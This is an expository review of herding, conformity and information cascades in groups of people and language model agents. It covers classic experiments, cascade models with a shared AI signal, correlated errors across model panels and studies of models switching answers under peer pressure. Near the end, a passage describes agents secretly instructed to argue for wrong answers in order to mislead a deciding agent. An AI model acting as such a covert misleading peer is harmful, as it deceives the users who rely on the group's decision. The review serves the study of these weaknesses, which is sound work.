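# Herding and conformity in groups where people and language model agents decide together

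## Herding, conformity and the settings in which people and AI agents decide together

Herding occurs when members of a group make the same choice because they see others make it or expect them to. Social scientists have studied this kind of influence among people since at least the mid-twentieth century. Some groups now also include language model agents ("agents"), programs that use a large language model to read information and then make choices or take actions, often without a person approving each step. People take advice from these agents, vote alongside them, or hand decisions over to them.

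Suppose a hiring committee of three people and three agents has to choose between an internal and an external candidate. The members vote in turn, and everyone sees the votes so far. Two agents, which have processed both files, go first and vote for the external candidate. The head of the department votes next. She left the interviews slightly in favour of the internal candidate, but when she sees the two votes, she wonders what she missed and votes for the external one. The other three members also vote for the external candidate, so the recorded vote is six to none.

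This committee is a mixed group because both people and agents cast votes that count towards the outcome. The head of department conformed by changing her stated judgement to match the others'. Conformity is something a single member does, and an observer can detect it only by knowing what that member would have said alone. The committee as a whole herded if the last three voters followed the tally, but not if they would have picked the external candidate anyway, and the minutes would look the same in either case.

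Her reasons matter too. She may have taken the agents' agreement as evidence that they were right, which psychologists call informational conformity. Or she may not have wanted to be the one person holding up the appointment. That would be normative conformity, which means following others to be accepted or to avoid standing out.

### Asch's line experiments

The classic evidence on conformity comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. In the experiments reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he gathered groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three. The students said aloud, in seating order, which of the three matched the single line. The task was easy, as 35 of the 37 students who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else made no mistakes, and their overall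 error rate was 0.7%.

In each group, however, all but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

Asch tested 123 students this way and collected 1,476 answers on trials where the majority was wrong. Of those answers, 36.8% were wrong, either matching the majority's choice or leaning its way. The students differed widely. Twenty-nine of them (24%) never gave in, while six gave in all twelve times. About three quarters therefore yielded at least once, and 95% resisted at least once. According to *The Psychologist*, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 gave the figure for yielding at least once and none gave the figure for resisting at least once.

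Later papers often quote 32% instead. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), for example, cites Asch's 1951 report for this figure and for a fall to 5.5% when the subject has an ally. The 32% figure probably comes from a preliminary abstract of the same studies, which Asch mentions in his monograph; 36.8% is the figure for the complete series. Asch also published a figure of 31.8%, but that is the error rate against a majority of exactly three.

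In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, published in *Scientific American* in November 1955, Asch reports on experiments in which he varied the size of the majority from one to fifteen. A single opponent hardly swayed anyone. Subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but the pressure did not grow substantially beyond that. Unanimity mattered more than size, as subjects with one truthful partner erred only a quarter as often as those facing a unanimous majority.

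A partner who disagreed with the majority reduced the subject's errors even when the partner was also wrong. When the partner picked a line still further off than the majority's, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. A partner who was less wrong than the majority helped less, cutting the majority's effect by about a third. If the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, the subject's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

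On this evidence, if one agent had voted early for the internal candidate, even for poor reasons, the head of department might have felt free to do the same. But Asch's subjects were judging the lengths of lines, where the answer was obvious, and the others in the room were fellow students. A dissenting program may influence people less than a dissenting student does, and the right choice between two decent candidates is far less certain.

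### Separating the two motives

Asch's students had both reasons to go along. They had to speak in front of their peers, and those peers seemed to be reporting what they saw. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate these motives. They gave 101 students versions of the same task, with three accomplices instead of a larger majority. Each student judged two series of lines and so faced a wrong majority 24 times.

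In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions, answered with buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights made 5.92. The researchers told another set of anonymous students that they were a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, about twice as many as the other anonymous students, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the group. The researchers attributed the increase to normative influence. The prize may instead have made the other players seem more careful and so more worth following, but the remarks about obligation favour Deutsch and Gerard's interpretation.

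The experimenters attributed the errors that remained under anonymity to informational influence, since people who judge such lines alone make almost none. But some social pressure probably remained, because the experimenters admitted that many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Each condition also had only 11 to 15 people, which further weakens this evidence. Commitment had a much larger effect. Students who first wrote their own answer on a signed sheet that they would hand in made an average of 2.52 errors face to face and 1.38 behind the partitions.

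Deutsch and Gerard also considered disagreement with a machine. In their example, someone judges which of two lines is longer, as in an optical illusion, and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. They wrote that the person might well change their mind, but that one could hardly call the influence normative "except in the most indirect sense". They did not test this. If they were right, the head of department followed the agents mainly because she thought they knew something. Indirect normative influence still matters in an office, though, because two human colleagues can see the screen and she may have to explain to them any decision to overrule the software.

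The distinction is harder to apply to the agents themselves. Asch could interview his students about their motives. With an agent, a researcher can observe that its answer changes after it receives the answers of others, and can test whether the change depends on who those others supposedly are, as Soffer and colleagues did by labelling them as human or AI. "Conformity" in an agent therefore describes its answers and does not imply a wish to be accepted.

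### Three causes of agreement

In Asch's interviews, some of the students who yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the majority right. Others suspected that the rest were "sheep" following the first person to answer, or that the whole majority had fallen for an optical illusion. These guesses match three ways in which a group can come to agree. Its members may have found the right answer independently, imitated one another, or drawn on a common source that misled them all in the same way.

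Three things could explain the six votes for the external candidate. The later voters may have copied the earlier ones. The three agents may run on the same model and have misread the same line of the same CV, in which case they made correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several members make on the same cases. Or the external candidate may simply be better.

Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that each agent picks the better of two candidates 80% of the time, and that both candidates are equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. A single agent's vote then makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of its choice. If three agents vote the same way and their errors are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third agents copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. The same is true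 if all three share a model and always make the same mistakes. Real cases will usually fall in between, because two copies of a model can give different answers if their instructions differ or if their text generation involves randomness.

Copying and shared errors need different remedies. A secret first ballot would stop members from copying each other but would not correct errors that agents share because they run on the same model. Using agents from three different developers would reduce those errors, though only partly if the models learned from much the same text, and it would not prevent copying. Warning people about either problem may not help much. Asch noted that students who suspected the others of following the first speaker like sheep, or of being fooled by an optical illusion, still went along with them.

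### The Music Lab experiment

To tell whether people are imitating each other, researchers need a record of what people choose when they cannot see each other's choices, and ideally several reruns of the same history. Real committees and markets provide only one run. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created reruns artificially in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a music website, now known as Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

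The researchers ran two experiments. In each, they randomly assigned visitors to nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, with about 700 people each, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, with about 1,400 people, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. All counts started at zero. The first experiment laid the songs out in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds with counts listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

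The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the world without counts. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share between two of the eight worlds, across all 28 pairs, and then averaged this over the 48 songs.

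Visible counts made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds with counts than in the world without them, and a song's success varied more between those eight worlds than chance differences between groups of independent listeners would explain. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

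Of the two results, the unpredictability is better evidence of imitation. If visitors had agreed only because they shared tastes or because some band names were catchier, the same songs would have won in every world. Common causes like these push parallel groups toward the same choices. Imitation makes choices more uniform within each group but drives the groups apart, because people copy whichever choices happened to be popular early in their own group.

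Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which the researchers attributed to the stronger social signal. That comparison is less secure than the rest because visitors were randomly assigned to worlds but not to experiments. The share of women rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second because recruitment had changed, though Salganik and colleagues doubted that this made a substantial difference. The sorted column also showed visitors which songs were popular and put those songs where they would look first. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, so position alone could have had a considerable effect on their choices.

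*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But later analyses of the human data found that songs with high appeal eventually recovered and that popularity moved closer to appeal as choices accumulated, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the Music Lab design with agents. This movement of a group's choices back towards what its members would choose independently is called self-correction.

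Music Lab shows that a group's verdict can depend heavily on who happens to choose first. For the hiring committee, the equivalent question is how the vote would have gone if the head of department had voted first. Because musical taste has no right answer, Music Lab cannot show that imitation made anyone's choice worse.

### Four arrangements

How far findings on herding and conformity apply to groups of people and agents depends on who sees whose answer, and when. In a committee where people and agents vote in turn as peers, each can influence the other. If a person votes first and is wrong, the agents that vote next may repeat the error, and their agreement will then seem to give it technical support when the next person votes.

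If the agents had no votes and each instead gave the head of department a separate recommendation, she would decide alone. This is an AI panel, in which several AI advisers give separate answers to one person. She has no human majority to hide in or stand out from, so what matters most is how she counts the recommendations. If three recommendations from one model move her as much as three independent opinions would, she is treating odds of 4 to 1 as 64 to 1. A panel creates another way for overreliance, which is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, to occur, because the number of advisers itself looks like evidence.

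In another version, the agents decide among themselves and send her a report with a three-to-nil vote for the external candidate, a paragraph of reasons and a button marked "approve". Her role is now human oversight, which means she monitors the system and can question, correct or stop it. She risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agents may also have herded before the report reached her. She cannot tell whether they copied one another or reached their verdicts separately unless the report includes the order of the votes, what each agent could see when it voted, and whether any of them changed its answer.

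The last arrangement has no committee. For example, a candidate may apply in turn to twenty companies that use the same screening agent, so each recruiter sees the same low score. This is a shared AI signal, one AI output that reaches many decision makers unchanged. If the score is wrong, it can mislead all twenty recruiters even though none of them knows what the others decided. If they can also see that earlier companies rejected the candidate, imitation adds to the effect, and an information cascade may start, in which each person follows earlier choices and their own choice no longer reflects what they privately know. Economists have modelled such cascades since the early 1990s. The twentieth recruiter may have met the candidate and liked her, but also sees a low score and nineteen rejections, which may all result from that same score.

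## Mathematical models of cascades that start from a shared AI signal

A recruiter who likes a candidate can still have good reason to reject her after seeing that nineteen other companies have done so. Two economics papers from 1992 explain why, and how a long line of people who all reason well can make the same mistake.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people who arrive one by one at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A.

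The second person infers that the first had a signal for A. Her own signal favours B, so the two cancel out, and she chooses A because of the 51% prior in its favour. She would also have chosen A if her signal had favoured it, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. The third person therefore faces the same decision as the second and makes the same choice. All 100 people end up at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm she does to the others by following the first person.

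Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, study a similar queue. Here the two options start out equally likely to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose each private signal is right 70% of the time. The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice and otherwise tosses a coin. If their choices match, the third person knows what the first signal was and that the second probably agreed with it. Together these outweigh one contrary signal, so he copies the first two whatever his own signal is. His choice therefore reveals nothing about his signal, and everyone after him copies too, in what is called an information cascade. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the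 first.

The first two people both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again, so it ends in a correct cascade 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) of the time, or about 75%. A queue of a thousand people is barely more accurate than one person deciding alone, who is right 70% of the time, because people see only one another's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if people could also see one another's signals, the evidence would keep accumulating and they would eventually settle on the right option.

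A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on so few signals. In the 1992 model, a single public announcement can break one, even if the announcement is less reliable than one person's private signal. A cascade is no harder to break after a million people have joined than after three, whereas conformity that comes from sanctions or a taste for fitting in gets firmer as more people join.

### Adding the AI's prediction

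In the restaurant example, everyone knew about the 51% before they looked at anyone's choice. An AI prediction that everyone sees works the same way, but may be far more informative. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build this shared signal into the cascade model in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. In their setting, users of a social platform judge one after another whether a news story is real or fake. Each user has a private impression and sees the AI's prediction and earlier users' judgments.

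To combine these pieces of evidence, the model gives each source a weight that depends on its accuracy:

L = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A source's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the source is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their weights add up. A source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one that is right 70% of the time has 0.85, and a coin toss has 0. The weight is positive for evidence that the story is real and negative for evidence that it is fake.

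Let P stand for the total of the public evidence. Before anyone has judged the story, P equals the AI's weight, with a plus sign if the AI predicts "real" and a minus sign if it predicts "fake". Each user adds the weight of her own impression to P and answers "real" if the result is positive and "fake" if it is negative. What happens next depends on how P compares with the weight of one person's impression:

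- If P lies between minus and plus that weight, her impression decides her answer. Later users can infer the impression, so P rises or falls by one person's weight.
- If P is at or above plus that weight, she answers "real" whatever her impression is. Her answer reveals nothing, so P stays where it is and everyone after her also answers "real".
- If P is at or below minus that weight, the same happens with "fake".

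The last two cases are the model's absorbing regions, which P never leaves after entering. P includes the AI's weight only once, however many people see the prediction, because a rational user knows that the others saw it too.

If the AI is at least as accurate as one person, P starts in an absorbing region. The first user follows the AI regardless of her own impression, and so does everyone after her. Lu and colleagues call this condition the Gateway. Bikhchandani and colleagues had found a similar threshold for a human leader. If the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers to it and a cascade starts at once. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that releasing weak public information before the first decision can leave some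 people worse off.

### A worked example

Suppose that people are 70% accurate, the AI is 60% accurate, and it predicts "real". P starts at 0.41. If the first user's impression is also "real", P rises to 1.25, which is above 0.85, and everyone after her answers "real". If her impression is "fake", P falls to −0.44 and the second user's impression decides his answer. If his impression is also "fake", P falls to −1.29 and a cascade against the AI starts. If it is "real", P returns to 0.41 and the third user is in the same position as the first.

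Let x be the chance that the crowd ends up agreeing with the AI when the AI is right. The first user agrees with the AI 70% of the time, and the crowd then does too. If she disagrees (30%) and the second user agrees (70%), the process starts again. So x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × x, which gives x = 0.7 / 0.79, or 89%.

Let y be the chance that the crowd overturns the AI when the AI is wrong. The first user must contradict the AI (70%). Then either the second user also contradicts it (70%), or the process starts again (30%). So y = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × y), which gives y = 0.49 / 0.79, or 62%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the crowd is right 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 78% of the time.

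An AI that is 70% accurate meets the Gateway condition. Everyone copies it, so the crowd is right exactly when the AI is, 70% of the time. This crowd is less accurate than the one with the less accurate AI. These figures and the other rows below are calculated from the model, not measured in experiments.

| AI accuracy | Crowd right when AI is right | Crowd right when AI is wrong | Crowd right overall |
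|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (1992 model) | – | – | 75% |
| 60% | 89% | 62% | 78% |
| 69% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 85% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The 70% row depends on how ties are broken. When the AI is exactly as accurate as a user and contradicts her, the evidence is tied, and Lu and colleagues assume that she follows the public evidence. If she tossed a coin instead, the AI would take the place of the first person in the 1992 model, and the crowd would be right 75% of the time. If the AI is 71% accurate, there are no ties, and the crowd is right 71% of the time under either rule.

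### Preserving correct predictions and correcting wrong ones

Above the Gateway, the crowd preserves every correct AI prediction and corrects none of the wrong ones. Below it, the crowd in this example preserves 89% of correct predictions and corrects 62% of wrong ones. If the AI becomes more accurate without crossing the Gateway, it is right more often, but both rates stay the same.

The crossing depends on how accurate people believe the AI to be. Suppose people could either defer to an AI or treat it as slightly less reliable than themselves. In the example, deferring gives the better result only if the AI's actual accuracy is above about 84.5%. If spreading a wrong prediction is twice as bad as abandoning a correct one, the threshold rises to about 92%.

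Trusting a weak AI too much reduces the crowd's accuracy more than trusting a strong one too little. If an AI's true accuracy is 55%, the crowd is right 55% of the time when people defer to it and about 77% of the time when they give it less weight than their own impressions. Underrating an AI that is 95% accurate lowers the crowd's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, to 87%.

Outsiders who read the record can make a larger error than the crowd if they mistake copies for independent opinions. When ten users in a row have copied an AI that is 85% accurate, the odds that they are right are about 6 to 1. An outsider who takes their answers for ten independent opinions, each 70% accurate, would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1, and the gap widens with every additional user who copies the AI.

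### How much weight people gave the AI

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment on misinformation. The data contained 480 sequences in which 11 people judged the same news item one after another. Each person made an initial judgment, looked at earlier participants' judgments and then gave a final answer, which later participants could see. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's prediction before their initial judgment, and in the rest they saw it after. The AI was correct on 75% of the 40 news items. People's private impressions, measured in a pilot study, were correct about 51.5% of the time.

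The first participants agreed with the AI only about 65% of the time, although fully rational people who knew these accuracies would all have copied it. All eleven participants agreed with the AI in 4% of sequences when they saw its prediction first and in 12% when they saw it later. The AI still influenced them. When it was wrong, the majority was right in only 33% to 38% of sequences, compared with roughly 54% in groups without AI.

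The researchers then estimated that people gave one AI prediction, on average, about half as much weight as their own impression (a ratio of 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.67). The prediction counted as much as about 3.5 earlier participants' judgments when people saw it after forming an impression, and as much as 6.1 when they saw it before. The relative accuracy of the AI and the participants would have justified giving it the weight of about 18 independent human impressions.

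The average participant was therefore below the Gateway, where private impressions still enter the record. This helped little because the impressions were barely more accurate than coin tosses. The reported rates imply that about 61% or 62% of the majorities were right, depending on when people saw the AI signal, whereas copying it would have made 75% of them right.

Participants also varied widely around the average. About 46% of those who saw the AI afterwards gave their own impression much more weight than the AI. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, with an estimated ratio of 1.8. In the model, someone in this second group who goes first copies the AI, so nobody after her can learn what she thought. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. In the sequences without AI, the researchers found no comparable group that would let a single peer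 override their own impression.

These groups come from a statistical model of people's choices in one experiment, with one set of news items, so the 20% may not carry over to other settings. Lu and colleagues also do not claim that their formulas for a cascade's direction hold for people who weigh evidence this way. The 78% in the worked example is a prediction about ideal reasoners.

The data also contradict the assumption that private impressions are independent, since some stories evidently struck most readers the same way. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on one news item to 100% on another, a much wider spread than chance would produce. In about a third of the sequences, people herded against the AI whether or not it was right.

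### Counting correlated votes

Agents that run on similar models may share far more of their errors than readers of the same news story do. Statisticians have a standard way to express what such votes are worth. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two voters. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The effective number of independent votes among n voters is then:

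n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n when votes are independent. If the votes are correlated, each shares some of its error with each of the n − 1 others, which makes the variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same expression for repeated samples from a single model.

If r is 0.4, nine agents count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1 independent votes. A hundred agents count as about 2.5. The total can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) sets out for panels of language models. By this measure, adding more agents of the same kind soon makes almost no difference.

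However, the effective number does not determine how often a majority is right, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. Suppose a large number of agents are each right 80% of the time and r is 0.4. If they all copy a single answer on 40% of questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 92% of the time. But if a fifth of the questions are misleading, and each agent gets only 29% of those right but 93% of the others, the average accuracy and r are the same, yet the majority gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. It is then right only about 80% of the time, no better than a single agent.

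### Measured correlation between models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

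The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though someone using a panel may not know in advance which model is best.

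A third of Kohli's items were those the human annotators disagreed on most, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that the human majority did not choose. Clear-cut questions might give a lower correlation.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same source of questions with 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They obtained larger numbers when they judged the panel by other criteria. Its errors in reproducing the full spread of human opinion matched those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers, and the variety of its errors was similar to that of 4.2 to 6.5 such answers. An effective number therefore means little unless the reader knows what the panel was supposed to estimate.

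Language models also share errors on questions with official answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of fifteen models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The researchers attribute many of the shared errors to attractive wrong options, like those in the trap questions above. In another field, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

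Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Many of the models tested are no longer current, but if that pattern holds, newer and better ones will not be more independent. The evidence on confident errors is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share them, but the comparison used 46 questions and was not statistically significant.

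### Algorithmic monoculture

The twenty companies that use one screening agent are an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose two recruiters each wrongly reject 30% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, both reject the same good candidate 9% of the time. If they switch to a shared screening tool that wrongly rejects only 20% of good candidates, each recruiter makes fewer mistakes, but a good candidate is now rejected by both 20% of the time.

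*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions across a market, even when it is more accurate on individual cases than the methods it replaces, because employers all miss the same good candidates. This can happen without any unexpected failure of the algorithm. It is not inevitable, but the conditions for it hold in a wide range of standard models.

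Later work gives less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in one model of a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that it does not seem grave. It leaves open whether the same holds in other models, including the 2021 model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. They also argue that it can both increase and reduce people's control over their prospects, and find none of the objections decisive against monoculture in general.

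The recruiter example gives some support to both sides. The shared tool makes a good candidate more likely to be rejected by every company, but it also raises the chance of an offer from each company from 70% to 80%. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, it would do better than the independent recruiters on both measures. The case against monoculture therefore depends on how accurate the shared tool is and on how much worse it is to be rejected everywhere than to be rejected once.

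### Yes-or-no questions and a fixed order

The sudden drop in the crowd's accuracy at the Gateway is partly due to the assumption that the AI gives a yes-or-no prediction of known accuracy. Lu and colleagues also analyse an AI that gives a graded score, which the first user follows only if it is extreme enough to outweigh her own impression. She follows it more often as the AI improves, but there is no single point at which everyone starts to copy it.

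Cascades can work differently when a question has more than two possible answers. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) includes an example with three possible states of the world and two actions. In this example, herding occurs whatever people believe at the start, provided they do not rule out any of the states. From the same starting beliefs, one sequence of early choices can bring people ever closer to certainty without a cascade, while another can lead to an incorrect cascade. The formulas for two options therefore do not apply directly to a committee with a shortlist of three.

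All the main models also fix the order in which people choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that if people could wait, the best-informed person would tend to go first, because she gains least from seeing what others do. That would start a cascade immediately. The group might do better if the least accurate members went first and the most accurate last, but Bikhchandani and colleagues could not easily see how that order would arise by itself. In a mixed group, language model agents can often answer within seconds, so they may well go first even when they are not the most accurate members.

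## Tests of single language models shown the answers of others

When agents vote in turn, the first can start a cascade, and later ones can prolong it if they readily drop their own answers for those already given. Researchers have mostly studied this readiness to switch by testing one model at a time, with simulated peers that appear only as text in its prompt.

### How the test works

The model first answers a multiple-choice question alone. The researcher then asks the same question in a fresh conversation, adds the answers that other participants supposedly gave, and checks whether the model's answer has changed. The flip rate is the share of answers that change.

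A flip rate does not show whether the changes did harm, because a model that changes ten answers out of a hundred may have corrected ten mistakes or made ten new ones. Soffer and colleagues therefore used only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. They then had all seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer and counted how often the model switched to it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, instead had the peers give the right answer on a random half of the questions and reported separately how often models followed right and wrong answers.

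### Confidence and uncertainty

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested mainly GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three sets of factual questions and three sets they class as opinion questions. They measured the model's confidence in each option as the probability it assigned to that option before seeing a peer's answer. A single peer then endorsed one of the options. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose the model's second most likely option, and 29% of the time when the peer chose the least likely. Even when the peer agreed with the model, 3% of answers changed, which suggests that rewording a prompt can by itself change a few answers.

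The model flipped most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Cho and colleagues call the second number the peer's "perceived confidence", although the peer expresses no confidence. Part of the finding therefore has little to do with social influence, since a model that rates two options almost equally needs little prompting to switch. A near-tie is a less plausible explanation for the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with nine or ten options each. There the model changed 25% of its answers even when the peer picked the option the model had rated least likely.

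Harder questions also make models conform more. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed vision models a coloured box and asked which of two other boxes matched it. As they made the colours more alike, Qwen2.5 32B followed the wrong majority more often, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity. Across all their models, however, confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect after the researchers controlled for difficulty. The apparent conflict with Cho and colleagues may arise because models are usually most confident on easy questions, and that study did not measure difficulty separately.

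Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tested the role of uncertainty with a version of the cascade problem. Nine models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, played a clinician, a lawyer and an investment analyst. The model had one private clue and saw the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt said that the clue and each adviser were 66.7% accurate in the medical scenario, 55% in the legal one and 70% in the investment one. The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight under probability theory.

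In the medical and investment scenarios, the models gave every source a weight below 1. In the legal scenario, they gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and each adviser a weight of about 1.55. Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty adds something like normative conformity.

The distortion is smaller than these weights suggest, because an adviser who is right 55% of the time provides very little evidence. A weight of 1.55 amounts to treating that adviser as right about 58% of the time. Each scenario also had its own level of uncertainty, so the effect may be due to the legal subject matter. The topic or wording probably does matter, because the private clue had a weight of 0.57 in the medical scenario and 0.85 in the investment one, although the stated accuracies were almost the same.

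### The size and unanimity of the majority

Asch found that the pressure to conform hardly grew beyond three opponents. In most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested, however, errors kept rising as the number of wrong peers approached ten, and some models then gave the wrong answer almost every time. Errors in a few large models levelled off after three or four peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured conformity with a set of reasoning problems called BenchForm. According to Zhong and colleagues, conformity there also rose with larger majorities, as well as with longer interactions.

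Studies disagree on whether models conform less when their peers are not unanimous. In Bellina and colleagues' tests, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers answered correctly and almost disappeared when half did. But Soffer and colleagues found that one correct peer among seven made no difference if it belonged to the same group as the majority. They also cite work by Liu, Zhang and colleagues in which a single correct ally made most models conform more. Bellina and colleagues used images with two possible answers, while the other two teams used multiple-choice text. We therefore can't safely assume that agents, like the people in Asch's experiments, conform less when they have one ally.

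*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that reads the answers and reasons of five peers and then decides on behalf of a user. Zero to five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

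Most of these models remained fairly accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time with five. A majority vote among five peers would also fail once three of them were wrong. The deciding agent therefore added little to a vote count, even though it was given the question and could have worked out the answer itself.

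### Arguments

Ko and colleagues also varied the arguments. With a single misleading peer, the agent's accuracy fell as the peer's argument lengthened from one sentence to three paragraphs. Appeals to credibility or logic could also sway the agent, depending on the task and the deciding model. More capable peers reduced accuracy more, but similarity may also matter. On several tasks, Qwen agents lost more accuracy to misleading peers running on Qwen2.5 14B than to peers running on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that a shared style makes arguments more persuasive. If so, copies of one model make the same mistakes and are also more easily persuaded by each other's mistaken arguments.

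When peers give reasons, the number of peers on each side can have little effect on whether a model changes its answer. When Cho and colleagues gave a model the percentage of peers behind each answer to a factual question, the correlation between the model changing its answer and the margin of agreeing over disagreeing peers was −0.37. When each peer gave a reason, the correlation weakened to −0.07, while the rate of changed answers rose from 22% to 30%. The model also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first.

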